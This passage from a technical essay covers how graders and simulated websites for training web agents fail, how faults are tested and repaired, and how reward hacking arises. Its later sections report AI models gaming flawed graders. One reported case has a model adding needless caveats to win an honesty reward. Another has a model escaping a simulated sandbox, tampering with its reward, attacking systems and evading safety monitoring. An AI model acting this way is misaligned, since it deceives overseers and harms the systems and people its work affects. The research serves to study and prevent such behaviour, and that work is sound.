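The Universal Verifier, their own system, rates every screenshot for its relevance to each checklist item, then examines the most relevant ones for that item. It passes few failed attempts but misses many successful ones. Using a newer model alone didn't match the Universal Verifier's results. Switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 reduced the share of failures passed from 45% to 10% on the first set, but raised the share of successes missed from 24% to 44%.

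Human labels aren't a perfect reference either. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that experts in Lù and colleagues' study had labelled as successes, and judged eight of them failures by their own guidelines.

A program is not necessarily more accurate than a judge, either. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on mobile and desktop tasks. A screenshot judge passed 15 to 28% of failed attempts, and checking programs written by AI passed 17 to 26%, in part because some checked the wrong place for the result. The paper's own system explores the application before deciding what to check, and it can return no verdict. It passed 5 to 14% of failed attempts but gave no verdict on 18 to 30% of attempts. The builder of the lodging site is less likely to check the wrong place, because they know which table holds the bookings.

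### How a small error rate distorts training

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the grader misses 5% of successes and passes 3% of failures. Taken together, those error rates would be better than those of any judge above. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the grader rewards 47.5 of them on average. The other 950 fail, and it rewards 28.5 of those. So 28.5 of the 76 rewarded attempts, or about 37%, are false successes.

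In general, if the agent's true success rate is *p*, the grader passes a share *f* of failures and misses a share *m* of successes, then

false share = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*]

The next table shows how this share falls as the agent improves. The last two columns use the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured with their own annotators.

| True success rate | 3% of failures passed, 5% of successes missed | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
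|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 97% | 59% |
| 5% | 37% | 86% | 22% |
| 20% | 11% | 57% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 25% | 1% |
| 80% | 1% | 8% | under 1% |

When few attempts succeed, the share of passed attempts that actually failed depends heavily on how often the grader passes a failure. At a 5% success rate, that share would be 69% instead of 22% using the Universal Verifier's rates from the outside annotators.

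Hard tasks need the most accurate graders. If the agent never succeeds at a task, eight attempts should all get 0 and have no effect on training. But if the grader passes 3% of failures, there is a 22% chance that it will reward at least one of the eight. If it rewards exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.875, and training strongly reinforces whatever the agent did wrong. A false pass can also make an impossible task look worth keeping. If a builder selects tasks by running each one four times, the same grader has an 11% chance of passing at least one attempt at a task the agent never completes.

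Missed successes matter more as the agent improves. When the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, fewer than one in 300 unrewarded attempts is correct. When it succeeds on 80%, 234 of every 1,000 attempts go unrewarded, and 40 of those (17%) are correct. Training discourages the agent from repeating these correct attempts.

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay constant and errors occur at random. In practice, a grader may pass the same kind of failure every time, and an agent may learn to produce more of those failures.

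### Side effects that cost nothing

A grader that always recognises the required result can still miss something else the user cares about. Pandya and colleagues instruct their database judge to accept extra changes as long as the required change is there. In their example, an agent marks an email as read and also stars it, and it would be harsh to fail the agent for adding the star.

On the lodging site, though, the same rule would give full reward to an agent that books flat E and then also books flat F, or adds travel insurance that nobody requested. The gap is even larger for tasks that only require information, because the judge compares answers and never receives the database differences. An agent asked for the price of a flat could book it and still pass.

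An attempt that adds insurance earns the same outcome reward as one that doesn't, so the outcome reward doesn't teach the agent to leave insurance out. If the successful attempts in a group happen to include insurance, training makes the agent more likely to buy it, along with repeating everything else those attempts did. The step judge could make buying it even more likely, since the click that adds the insurance takes effect.

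Unwanted changes are common even among successful attempts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal, the agent also made a change that the user hadn't authorised. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first, but the rate was still 4.1% on unambiguous tasks. A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made such changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

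*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that agents damaged records in 20 runs of one business software task, and that the task's grader scored 18 of these runs as successes. In those 18, the agent had left the status of a change request unchanged but altered other text, such as its description or closing notes.

The alternative is to list the changes that the agent may make and forbid all others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines the violations as

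unauthorised changes = changes made − (changes the user authorised + bookkeeping changes)

The minus sign here means removing every permitted change from the list of changes made. When a request is ambiguous, the user has authorised nothing yet, so any change the agent makes before asking for clarification is a violation. The grader uses the record of the agent's actions, so it can also catch a change that the agent later reversed.

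For the Lisbon task, the list would permit one booking of flat E, a payment of €264, three blocked nights and the automatic message to the host. The bookkeeping changes would include the search history and the time of the last login. A correct attempt will fail if it makes a change the builder forgot to list. Suppose three of eight attempts book flat E, and one of those three saves a few flats as favourites while comparing them. If favourites aren't on the list, that attempt gets an advantage of −0.25 instead of +0.625. Training then discourages everything the agent did in that attempt, including reading the cancellation terms.

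A language model could decide which extra changes matter, but doing so reliably is difficult. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to flag side effects, only about 7% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may do better. Rosset and colleagues run a separate check for side effects after the attempt, because nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong.

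For a site with its own database, a practical compromise is to be strict about some tables and lenient about others. The lodging grader could fail any attempt that adds an extra booking, payment or message, and ignore changes to favourites and search history. It should also be strict about account settings. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) counts changed settings, added privileges and lost data as damage. The researchers tested their check beforehand by deliberately damaging databases and confirming that it detected the damage.

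The builder could also deduct part of the reward instead of failing the attempt, but the effect depends on how the other attempts went. Suppose a success earns 1 point and the builder deducts half a point for unwanted insurance. If two attempts succeed without insurance, one succeeds with it and five fail, the average reward is 0.31. The attempt with insurance earns 0.5, which is above average, so training encourages it. If seven attempts succeed without insurance and one succeeds with it, the average is 0.94, and the same deduction discourages buying insurance. Early in training, when most attempts fail, only a larger deduction or failing the attempt would discourage it.

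## Testing and repairing an environment

When an attempt at the Lisbon task ends with a reward of 0, the agent may have booked the wrong flat. It could also be that the guest counter didn't register the agent's clicks, the last reset left flat E marked as taken, or the grader checked the wrong account. Pandya and colleagues therefore treat every scored rollout as a test of the agent, the site, the task and the grader together.

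How much a hidden fault harms training depends on how consistently it occurs. If the guest counter never works, all eight attempts fail and the agent learns nothing from the outcome reward. If it works in only some attempts, the others score below average, and training discourages whatever the agent did in them. If a judge scores every step, even a permanent fault does harm, because each click on the broken counter earns 0 and the agent learns to avoid guest counters.

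Builders test the environment before training on it. They test the site before the grader, because they can't test the grader on a correct booking until the site can record one.

### Checking functions through the page

The tester uses a browser to try each function that the chosen user flows need, then checks the database for the effect. Both steps are necessary. Pandya and colleagues' code-hosting site had working server code that no control on the page could reach, so testing the server alone would have missed the fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of environments for tool-using agents, found the opposite fault in a clinical benchmark, where a tool reports a change that it never makes and the grader accepts the report as evidence.

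An agent should do some of this testing, because people work around awkward controls without noticing. For example, an agent may be unable to operate a guest-count control that a person can set. It then leaves the count at its default, and every booking that depends on the number of guests fails.

Four human reviewers in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* found that, on average, 90% of functions worked on AI-built copies of websites. Navigation and forms always worked, but filters worked 88% of the time and search even less often. The same team analysed 39 of 136 sites that its system, VeriEnv, had failed to build properly, most often because of incomplete setup, such as a missing script to start the server.

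Echoverse requires at least 95% of the claims about a site to hold. This is less strict than it sounds, because one booking uses many functions. If each function works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a flow that needs ten of them works only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. The rule against open blockers is therefore the more important safeguard.

### Proving that a task can be done

According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the usual way to prove that a task can be solved is to run a reference sequence of actions and compare the final state with the expected one. The actions should go through the web page itself. VeriEnv's checking programs instead query the site's data through separate commands, so they can confirm that a cheapest flat exists even if the search page fails to show it. The reviewers judged 90% of VeriEnv's tasks executable.

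A program can also search for a solution. In Zhang and colleagues' study of verified synthetic websites, the search starts from the task's first page and tries every available action, then every action from each resulting state, up to a fixed number of steps. With 30 actions available on each page, there are 810,000 sequences of just four actions, although many lead to the same state.

Echoverse's checking agent can also read the site's source code, which helps it tell an impossible task from a hard one. The team doesn't use any model it later trains or tests for this checking, so that the selection of tasks doesn't favour one model's strengths.

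A task may be sound even if every available model fails it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) audited nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions. But an environment can accept its reference solution and still be flawed. A manual check of 20 environments found that six had a wrong expected answer or required a format that the instruction didn't specify, such as exact spacing between items.

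A deliberately impossible task needs proof that it has no solution. For example, if the builder has marked every suitable flat as taken on 13 March, a database query should find no flat that fits. The task also needs a label marking it as intentionally impossible, or a repair agent may "fix" it by making a flat available.

### Testing the grader on known attempts

A grader can still have errors after expert review. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and 68.3% of all the tasks were discarded. A year later, 26 of the 500 approved tasks still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

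*Veritas* tests graders on attempts whose correct verdict is already known. For customer-service tasks, these include an agent's full run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. Depending on the benchmark, the grader has to accept the reference solution, reject some of the other attempts, and give the same verdicts three times. A person examines every verdict that differs from the intended one.

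The team also removes one check from the grader at a time to see whether any known attempt reveals that it is missing. On the lodging site, if the builder removes the check for four guests, attempts that book flats A to D won't reveal the gap, because the grader still rejects them for the wrong flat. Only a booking of flat E for the wrong number of guests will reveal it. The builder therefore needs bad attempts that each break a single condition, as well as several good attempts that differ in harmless ways, such as adding a note to the host.

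VeriEnv's reviewers judged only 76% of its graders correct. If faults in tasks and graders were independent, about 68% of the tasks would be both executable and correctly scored (0.90 × 0.76, where 0.90 is the share of executable tasks). But the reviewers examined about 30 instances, so the 76% could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

A grader that has passed its tests can also stop working later. In Echoverse's team-chat environment, the grader gradually stopped matching the data, until only 34% of tasks could be graded. Realigning the grader with the data raised that share to 99%. A builder should rerun the known attempts whenever the seed data change.

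### Replaying after a reset

VeriEnv found that rerunning the checking programs reliably detects reset errors, the main cause of its wrong verdicts. On the lodging site, the builder can record a correct booking, reset the site, let an agent cancel bookings and upload photos, reset again and replay the recording. The database should match the starting copy after each reset, and the replay should receive the same verdict as the original booking.

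If a language model does the grading, replaying the reference solution also tests whether its grades are consistent. *ProbeAgent* reports 225 replays of reference solutions in 72 environments with language-model judges, and the rewards never varied, though a consistent judge can still be wrong.

Tasks may also depend on things that a reset doesn't control. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which examines the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, uses the term "task drift" for changes caused by package versions, outside services or web content. In the paper's pilot runs, auditing the tasks did not reliably catch drift. A lodging site that loads its map from an outside company could break without anyone editing it, so the builder should replay the booking with the internet disconnected.

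Planned edge cases also need replaying. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents on tasks where something changes partway through, reports that the change never happened in three of 12 attempts in a restarted batch. If the rival guest on the lodging site never takes flat E, an agent that correctly books E may score 0 because the grader accepts only F.

### Sorting failures by cause

Some faults appear only when agents attempt the tasks, so someone has to read the failed rollouts. Zhang and colleagues go through these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

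1. Is there no sequence of actions that completes the task? The environment is at fault.
2. Did the site reject a change, or end up in a state that breaks its own rules? The failure belongs to the handling of saved data.
3. Did the agent score above 0.8 for progress without completing the task? The reward doesn't match the goal.
4. Otherwise, the agent chose a wrong element, planned badly or ran out of steps.

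This order avoids faulting the agent for an impossible task, but the third question is unreliable. With six equally weighted conditions, an agent that books flat F meets five of them and scores 0.83. The procedure would locate the fault in the reward, although the agent failed to find the cheapest flat. A person should check these cases.

Pandya and colleagues assign each failure to the layer that has to change: the database, the server code, the interface, the task's wording or the grader. If the cause is unclear, they prefer to repair, because withholding a task does less harm than teaching the wrong lesson. They prioritize causes that affect many tasks. In the lodging environment, fixing a faulty guest-count control raised the share of completable bookings from 48% to 78%. In the forum environment, interface repairs and faster page loading raised the number of tasks solved in one group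 of 37 from zero to 36.

Zhang and colleagues calculate a priority for each fault:

priority = λ₁ × severity + λ₂ × log(1 + dependent faults) + λ₃ × scope − λ₄ × cost

Dependent faults are the downstream faults that this one affects, scope is the number of affected pages and tasks, and the λs are fixed weights. The logarithm makes each additional dependent fault count for less. The system repairs a fault only after repairing everything that fault depends on.

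In one example, the task is to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 in a simulated shop with four faults. The route to the cart was missing. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the database, and the checkout had no button to place the order. Repairing any one of these faults alone would leave the reward at 0, even though each might look like the reason for the failure. A builder who kept only repairs that immediately raised the pass rate would therefore discard the first three.

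### Reviewing the repairs

After each repair, Echoverse's agents repeat the checks and undo the change if it has broken something else. In *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where agents operate the environments through software tools, the model to be trained also attempts some representative tasks before an independent reviewer accepts the environment.

Such trial runs can reveal faults that the other tests miss. Huang and colleagues describe one kind, a missing mechanism, which lets the model bypass the behaviour the task should teach. On the lodging site, for example, a task might be meant to teach the agent to ask for the number of guests, but the simulated user volunteers it. The site works, the task is solvable and the grader is correct, but the agent gets no practice at asking.

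A repair must also never reduce what a task requires. Pandya and colleagues treat any such reduction as a new fault, even if the pass rate improves. If the guest counter on the lodging site is stuck at one, the right repair is to fix the counter. Rewriting the Lisbon task for one guest would also make it solvable, but the agent would no longer have to use the counter or rule out flats that are too small.

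The rule allows some changes that make success easier. If the grader rejects "264 euros" because it accepts only "€264", accepting both corrects the grader without weakening the instruction. Adding a tie-break between two equally cheap flats is also acceptable, because it clarifies the task and removes no requirement.

### Failed and invalid episodes

Even a well-tested site will sometimes crash during training. Amazon AGI Lab asks when developers should mark an episode (a rollout) as invalid rather than failed, but leaves the question open. A workable rule is to mark it failed if the agent had a fair chance and didn't complete the task, and invalid if an outside fault prevented a fair verdict. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes training agents to operate phones, makes a similar distinction and notes that failed attempts can still be useful for learning.

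Suppose three of eight attempts at the Lisbon task succeed, three fail, and the server crashes during the other two. If the crashes count as 0, the average reward is 0.375 and each crashed attempt gets an advantage of −0.375, the same as if the agent had booked the wrong flat. If the developer excludes the crashes, the average reward of the remaining six attempts is 0.5. Successes then get +0.5, failures get −0.5, and the crashes have no effect on the model.

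*iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on training a coding model, describes this problem as infrastructure failure "being learned as policy failure". Its solution was to retry after any system error on a fixed list, and to leave attempts that still could not be judged out of both the group's average and the update. Errors not on the list still counted against the model. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also excludes episodes with such faults from the update.

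Invalid episodes can be common. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, timeouts invalidated about 6 to 7% of rollouts until the team reduced the load on its overloaded disks, which cut the share to below 1%. If timeouts occur at random, about 40% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one invalid rollout at the higher rate, and fewer than 8% do at the lower rate.

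Excluding too many attempts is also a mistake. One classifier described in *EnvOS* would have excluded 25 genuine model failures. Elsewhere, the same project made the opposite error and scored a provider's message about a session limit as the model's decision. An agent that clicks in a loop until its steps run out has failed, and its attempt should not be excluded as a timeout. On the lodging site, a session expiry that the builder planned is part of the task, while a server running out of memory is a fault in the environment. Longer attempts are more likely to crash, so excluding crashed attempts may bias the results towards short, easy tasks. The builder should retry crashed attempts from a clean copy and report how many were invalid.

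### How repair affected the trained model

Pandya and colleagues repaired their lodging environment in two rounds. A model trained on data from the first version succeeded at 16.2% of the environment's tasks, while one trained on data from the second version succeeded at 38.5%. GPT-5.4, whose successful rollouts the models learned to imitate, succeeded at 50.4%.

The site, the tasks and the grader all changed together, so the gain can't be credited to the guest-count repair or any other single change. A site must record the number of guests before it can supply valid tasks that depend on it, so the repair created new tasks as well as fixing old ones. The correct answers also came from the repaired database.

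The team tested each model in its own version of the environment, so the test changed along with the training. Pandya and colleagues argue that changing only the site or only the grader would not be a well-defined experiment in their system. Running both models on the same tasks in the repaired site would still separate the effect of better training from that of a different test, though it would not show which repair was responsible.

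### What each check contributed

Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring the value of individual checks. They had language models generate 500 websites, each with 15 to 30 pages, in six fields: shopping, social media, banking, education, health care and government. They used 350 sites for training, 75 for adjusting the method and 75 for testing.

Before repair, the average site had 12.4 faults, and 48.6% of tasks could be completed. Fixed rules that checked details such as links and data types raised this share to only 53.2%. In a separate audit, 96% of the faults reported by such rules were real, but the rules found only 39% of the faults present. The full system added language models that checked content, consistency between pages and whether tasks could be completed. It reduced faults to 3.3 per site and raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%, taking about 18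 minutes per site.

The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time and trained a small agent on the resulting sites:

| Part removed | Faults per site | Feasible tasks | Saved changes that broke a rule | Agent's success on test sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 94.8% | 2.8% | 58.7% |
| Feasibility checks | 4.9 | 75.6% | 5.2% | 38.5% |
| Semantic checks, such as "TBD" for a price | 6.7 | 80.4% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
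| Validation of saved changes | 3.4 | 93.9% | 14.3% | 48.1% |
| Consistency checks | 5.8 | 84.3% | 6.8% | 48.8% |
| Rechecking of related faults | 4.5 | 88.1% | 4.9% | 52.6% |
| Priority order for repairs | 3.9 | 90.2% | 3.7% | 54.0% |

The number of faults is a poor guide to the harm they do. Removing the feasibility checks added only 1.6 faults per site but lowered the agent's performance by 20.2 percentage points, the largest drop in the table. Removing the validation of saved changes barely changed the number of faults but lowered performance by 10.6 points. When the researchers put individual kinds of fault back into repaired sites, missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms again did more damage than the more common errors in content.

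The system used its own feasibility test to guide repairs, so a high score on that test might partly reflect flaws the test misses. A separately written search program found 92.9% of tasks feasible, and the paper's own replay of a sample found 91.7% feasible. The training results are harder to generalise, because faulty tasks may do less harm to a large language model that already knows how websites work than to such a small agent.

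### An acceptance checklist for the lodging site

Before training begins, the builder of the invented site can require it to pass these tests:

| Test | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Operate search, calendar, guest counter, filters, checkout and cancellation in a browser | Every function that a task needs works, and the database records the right change |
| Book flat E, then search as a second guest for 13 March | Flat E no longer appears, and the server refuses a second booking |
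| Run a reference solution for every possible task | It reaches the goal through the page and earns 1 |
| Query the data for every deliberately impossible task | No flat meets all the requirements |
| Score several correct bookings that differ in harmless ways | All earn 1 |
| Score an empty attempt, an unconfirmed booking, flat D, flat E for one guest, flat E on the wrong nights, and flats E and F together | All earn 0 |
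| Remove each check from the grader in turn | At least one known verdict changes |
| Reset after a messy rollout and replay a correct booking three times | The starting data match, and the verdict is the same each time |
| Run each planned edge case eight times | It occurs in every attempt |
| Stop the server during one attempt, and let an agent loop until its steps run out in another | The first is invalid and excluded, and the second earns 0 |
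| Read 60 randomly chosen failures from trial runs | None is due to the site, task or grader, which gives about 95% confidence that such faults cause fewer than 5% of failures |
| Compare every repaired task with its original wording | No task asks for less |

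## What agents learn from faulty rewards

An environment that passes every test on the acceptance checklist may still contain a flaw that no tester thought of, and an agent that makes thousands of attempts is likely to run into it. If a behaviour reliably earns false passes, training makes it more common. Earning reward without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

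### How a shortcut takes over

Suppose the builder of the invented lodging site adds a task that asks for a recommendation instead of a booking. A language model grades the agent's closing message but can't consult the database. To find the cheapest suitable flat, the agent has to open each listing and read the cancellation terms, and it usually fails at this. In 3% of its attempts, it happens to name the first flat it saw and describe a careful comparison it never made. The grader accepts 60% of these messages.

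With 128 rollouts per update, the shortcut earns about two rewards per update (128 × 0.03 × 0.6 ≈ 2.3). If the other seven attempts in a group fail, training strongly reinforces the accepted one, so the next batch of rollouts contains a few more made-up comparisons. This effect is strongest when about half of all attempts earn a reward this way, because nearly every group then contains both passes and failures. By that point the agent seldom reads cancellation terms, so there are few honest successes left to reinforce. If the judge eventually passes all eight attempts in every group, their scores no longer differ, and training does nothing to correct the habit.

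*Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in simulated apps. The researchers also used the test's own grader as a training reward. On tasks that called for a single change, the agent learned to fill its entry with increasingly complex code, which caused the language-model judge to pass it wrongly. Adding a check on the style of entries stopped this.

### Which shortcuts an agent finds

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the shortcut is easy to track. Prime Intellect, an AI training company, secretly rewarded a small language model for using a particular word that had nothing to do with its task:

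reward = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden score

The visible score measures how well the answer follows the stated rules, such as writing exactly five sentences. The hidden score is 1 if the answer contains the word and 0 otherwise, and *w* sets its weight. The prompt never mentions the hidden score.

In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word:

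| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Updates until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

The word "Tuesday" appeared in about one story in 600 at the start of training and in 47.7% of stories after 100 updates. Prime Intellect concludes that no shortcut is rare enough to be safe, and that a rare one only takes longer to learn.

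The hidden reward paid out every time, whereas a real judge accepts a given shortcut only some of the time. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates:

exposure = share of attempts that use the shortcut × share of those that the judge accepts

Researchers trained a small model on maths problems, using language-model judges that sometimes accept empty answers such as a lone bracket. A shortcut took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure before training, meaning the share of attempts that used the shortcut and were accepted. The shortcut that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. On the lodging site, the made-up comparison has an exposure of 1.8%. The agent would probably learn it before a trick that the judge accepts 95% of the time but the agent tries in only 0.5%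 of attempts, since that trick has an exposure of about 0.5%.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted how well it resisted exploitation. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

Lyu and colleagues had to add the shortcuts to the model's earlier training because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or about 0.01%. At that rate, one of their runs, with 300 updates of 256 answers each, would contain about eight such answers. Their runs without added shortcuts showed no exploitation. A shortcut can therefore be too rare to matter in a short run, although it has more chances to appear in a longer one.

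Models also differ in how readily they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned to exploit flawed coding tasks very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. Without encouragement in the prompt, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%.

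The difficulty of the honest task matters too. Prime Intellect kept the hidden word "silver" and varied how the visible score worked:

| How the visible score works | Visible score during training | Updates until half of answers earn the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| The answer must follow every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | perfect from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule is enough | perfect from the start | 51 |
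| Average over all rules | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The "silver" shortcut spread fastest where the model could not improve its visible score, either because the task was hopeless or because the score was already perfect. A moderately difficult task slowed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.

Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, saw exploitation only on hard problems. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. A shortcut took hold only on the hard set in seven pairs, and only on the easy set in none. The two results probably differ because the rewards work differently. Prime Intellect's hidden reward is added to the visible score, so even a perfect answer can gain from it. With a judge that only passes or fails an answer, a model that already solves the problem gains nothing from a shortcut. On hard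 problems, an accepted shortcut is often the only success in its group, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones.

A pass-or-fail grader is fairly safe for a lodging task that the agent nearly always completes, because the agent has little reward left to gain. If the builder adds a judge that scores every step, the agent can again raise its reward by making clicks that look productive, without getting any better at booking.

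Rewarding the word "Tuesday" also made other words more common. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, apparently because stories that name a day of the week tend to be concrete adventures rather than fairy tales. Training strengthens whatever accompanies the shortcut, which is one reason a habit learned in a few faulty environments can appear in other settings.

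### Anthropic's rollback and review

AI companies rarely publish such problems in their own training, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had spread from training environments that did mention one. The model also kept raising its score on an honesty reward by adding more and more disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before these habits appeared, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

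A well-meant reward can teach an agent to give needless warnings. If a judge on a lodging site gives credit for admitting uncertainty, the agent may end every booking with a warning that the price could have changed, even when the checkout has just confirmed it. A single warning does no harm, but a customer who gets one every time can't tell when to take it seriously.

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack rewards, and it has been building tools to detect such habits since then. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. A person had to judge every flagged problem, and new faults appeared faster than the company could fix them. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on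 the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. The company tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide what it is doing.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. Rewards and environments now have to follow a common specification. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. Only some of the flagged environments rewarded cheating, while others had broken tasks or wrong settings.

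The automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Pandya and colleagues' rule, to repair whenever the cause of a failure is unclear, would have guarded against these mistaken dismissals but would also have led to some unnecessary repairs.

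Public environments have similar problems. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models looked for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without access to the graders' code. They found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 10%, because models told to cheat will find flaws that ordinary training might never reach.

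### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat in training may go on to do harm elsewhere, which is a greater concern than notes to an absent reviewer. Anthropic tested this by training a model of its large Opus class on 80 of the company's own environments. In each one, either a model had hacked the reward during a real training run or a quality review had revealed a way to do so. The researchers then placed the trained model in simulated scenarios, where another language model made up the result of every action. They also ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the same model before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models.

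The model trained on the 80 environments strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. It broke out of the simulated system meant to contain it, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. None of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree.

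One scenario in a September 2026 assessment by Anthropic was a simplified attack on an outside company, in which the assigned exercise had no honest solution. The model trained to hack rewards, which the assessment identifies as a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the attack in 38% of runs (uncertainty range about 26 to 52%), while eight other Claude models never did.

Anthropic published a related result in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. "Emergent misalignment" is the spread of misconduct from a narrow fault in training to unrelated situations. The team first taught a model about certain shortcuts, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on invented documents about them, and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production work. Models that learned to cheat also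 misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Three measures reduced the spread: preventing the cheating, broadening the model's safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that it may use the shortcut.

A replication with open models found a weaker effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most runs led to cheating, but broader misconduct was inconsistent. When the prompt described the shortcuts, the worst models averaged 4 to 6% misaligned responses over several tests. When the models learned about the shortcuts from documents instead, one reached 12.8%, largely because it scored 65% on a single test about framing a colleague. In two of the four models,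 the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning. Some of the misconduct in such experiments may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

Anthropic's 80-environment experiment has limits. The company chose all the environments for their faults, whereas faulty environments make up a small part of a production mix. The comparison with the earlier copy rules out the original model as the source of the behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of cheating from that of more reinforcement learning in general. Separating them would take a copy trained for as long on 80 sound environments, and Anthropic's summary doesn't mention one. Anthropic also credits its quality control as a major reason why its released models behave better. That is plausible, but testing it would take two production runs that differ only in how well people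 had checked the environments.

Some evidence comes from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that was not designed to teach cheating. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined saved copies of a model from this run and measured reward-seeking, a general tendency to do what one believes a grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can repeat a narrow trick without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as good behaviour scores well.

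For each saved copy, the researchers trained one version on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. A second version got documents with the preferences reversed. They then compared how often each version used the style:

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards the style − rate when the grader rewards the opposite

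If a version uses the style 70% of the time when the grader rewards it and 20% when the grader rewards the opposite, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed the developer's preference over the grader's would have a negative gap. The gap grew between the early and late copies, while the effect of other authorities stayed near zero. In two tests of honesty, the late copy's behaviour also depended far more on what it had read about the grader than the early copy's did.

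Højmark and colleagues also applied the measure to two open models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. In one, based on GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap on one style was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose much less. So reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader even without specially chosen faults, and training on faults can strengthen this effect. But a preference about coding style is very different from an attack on another company.

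Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, or of its models' unauthorised actions on real systems in 2026. Its investigators found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the most serious of those cases.

### What happened on faulty websites

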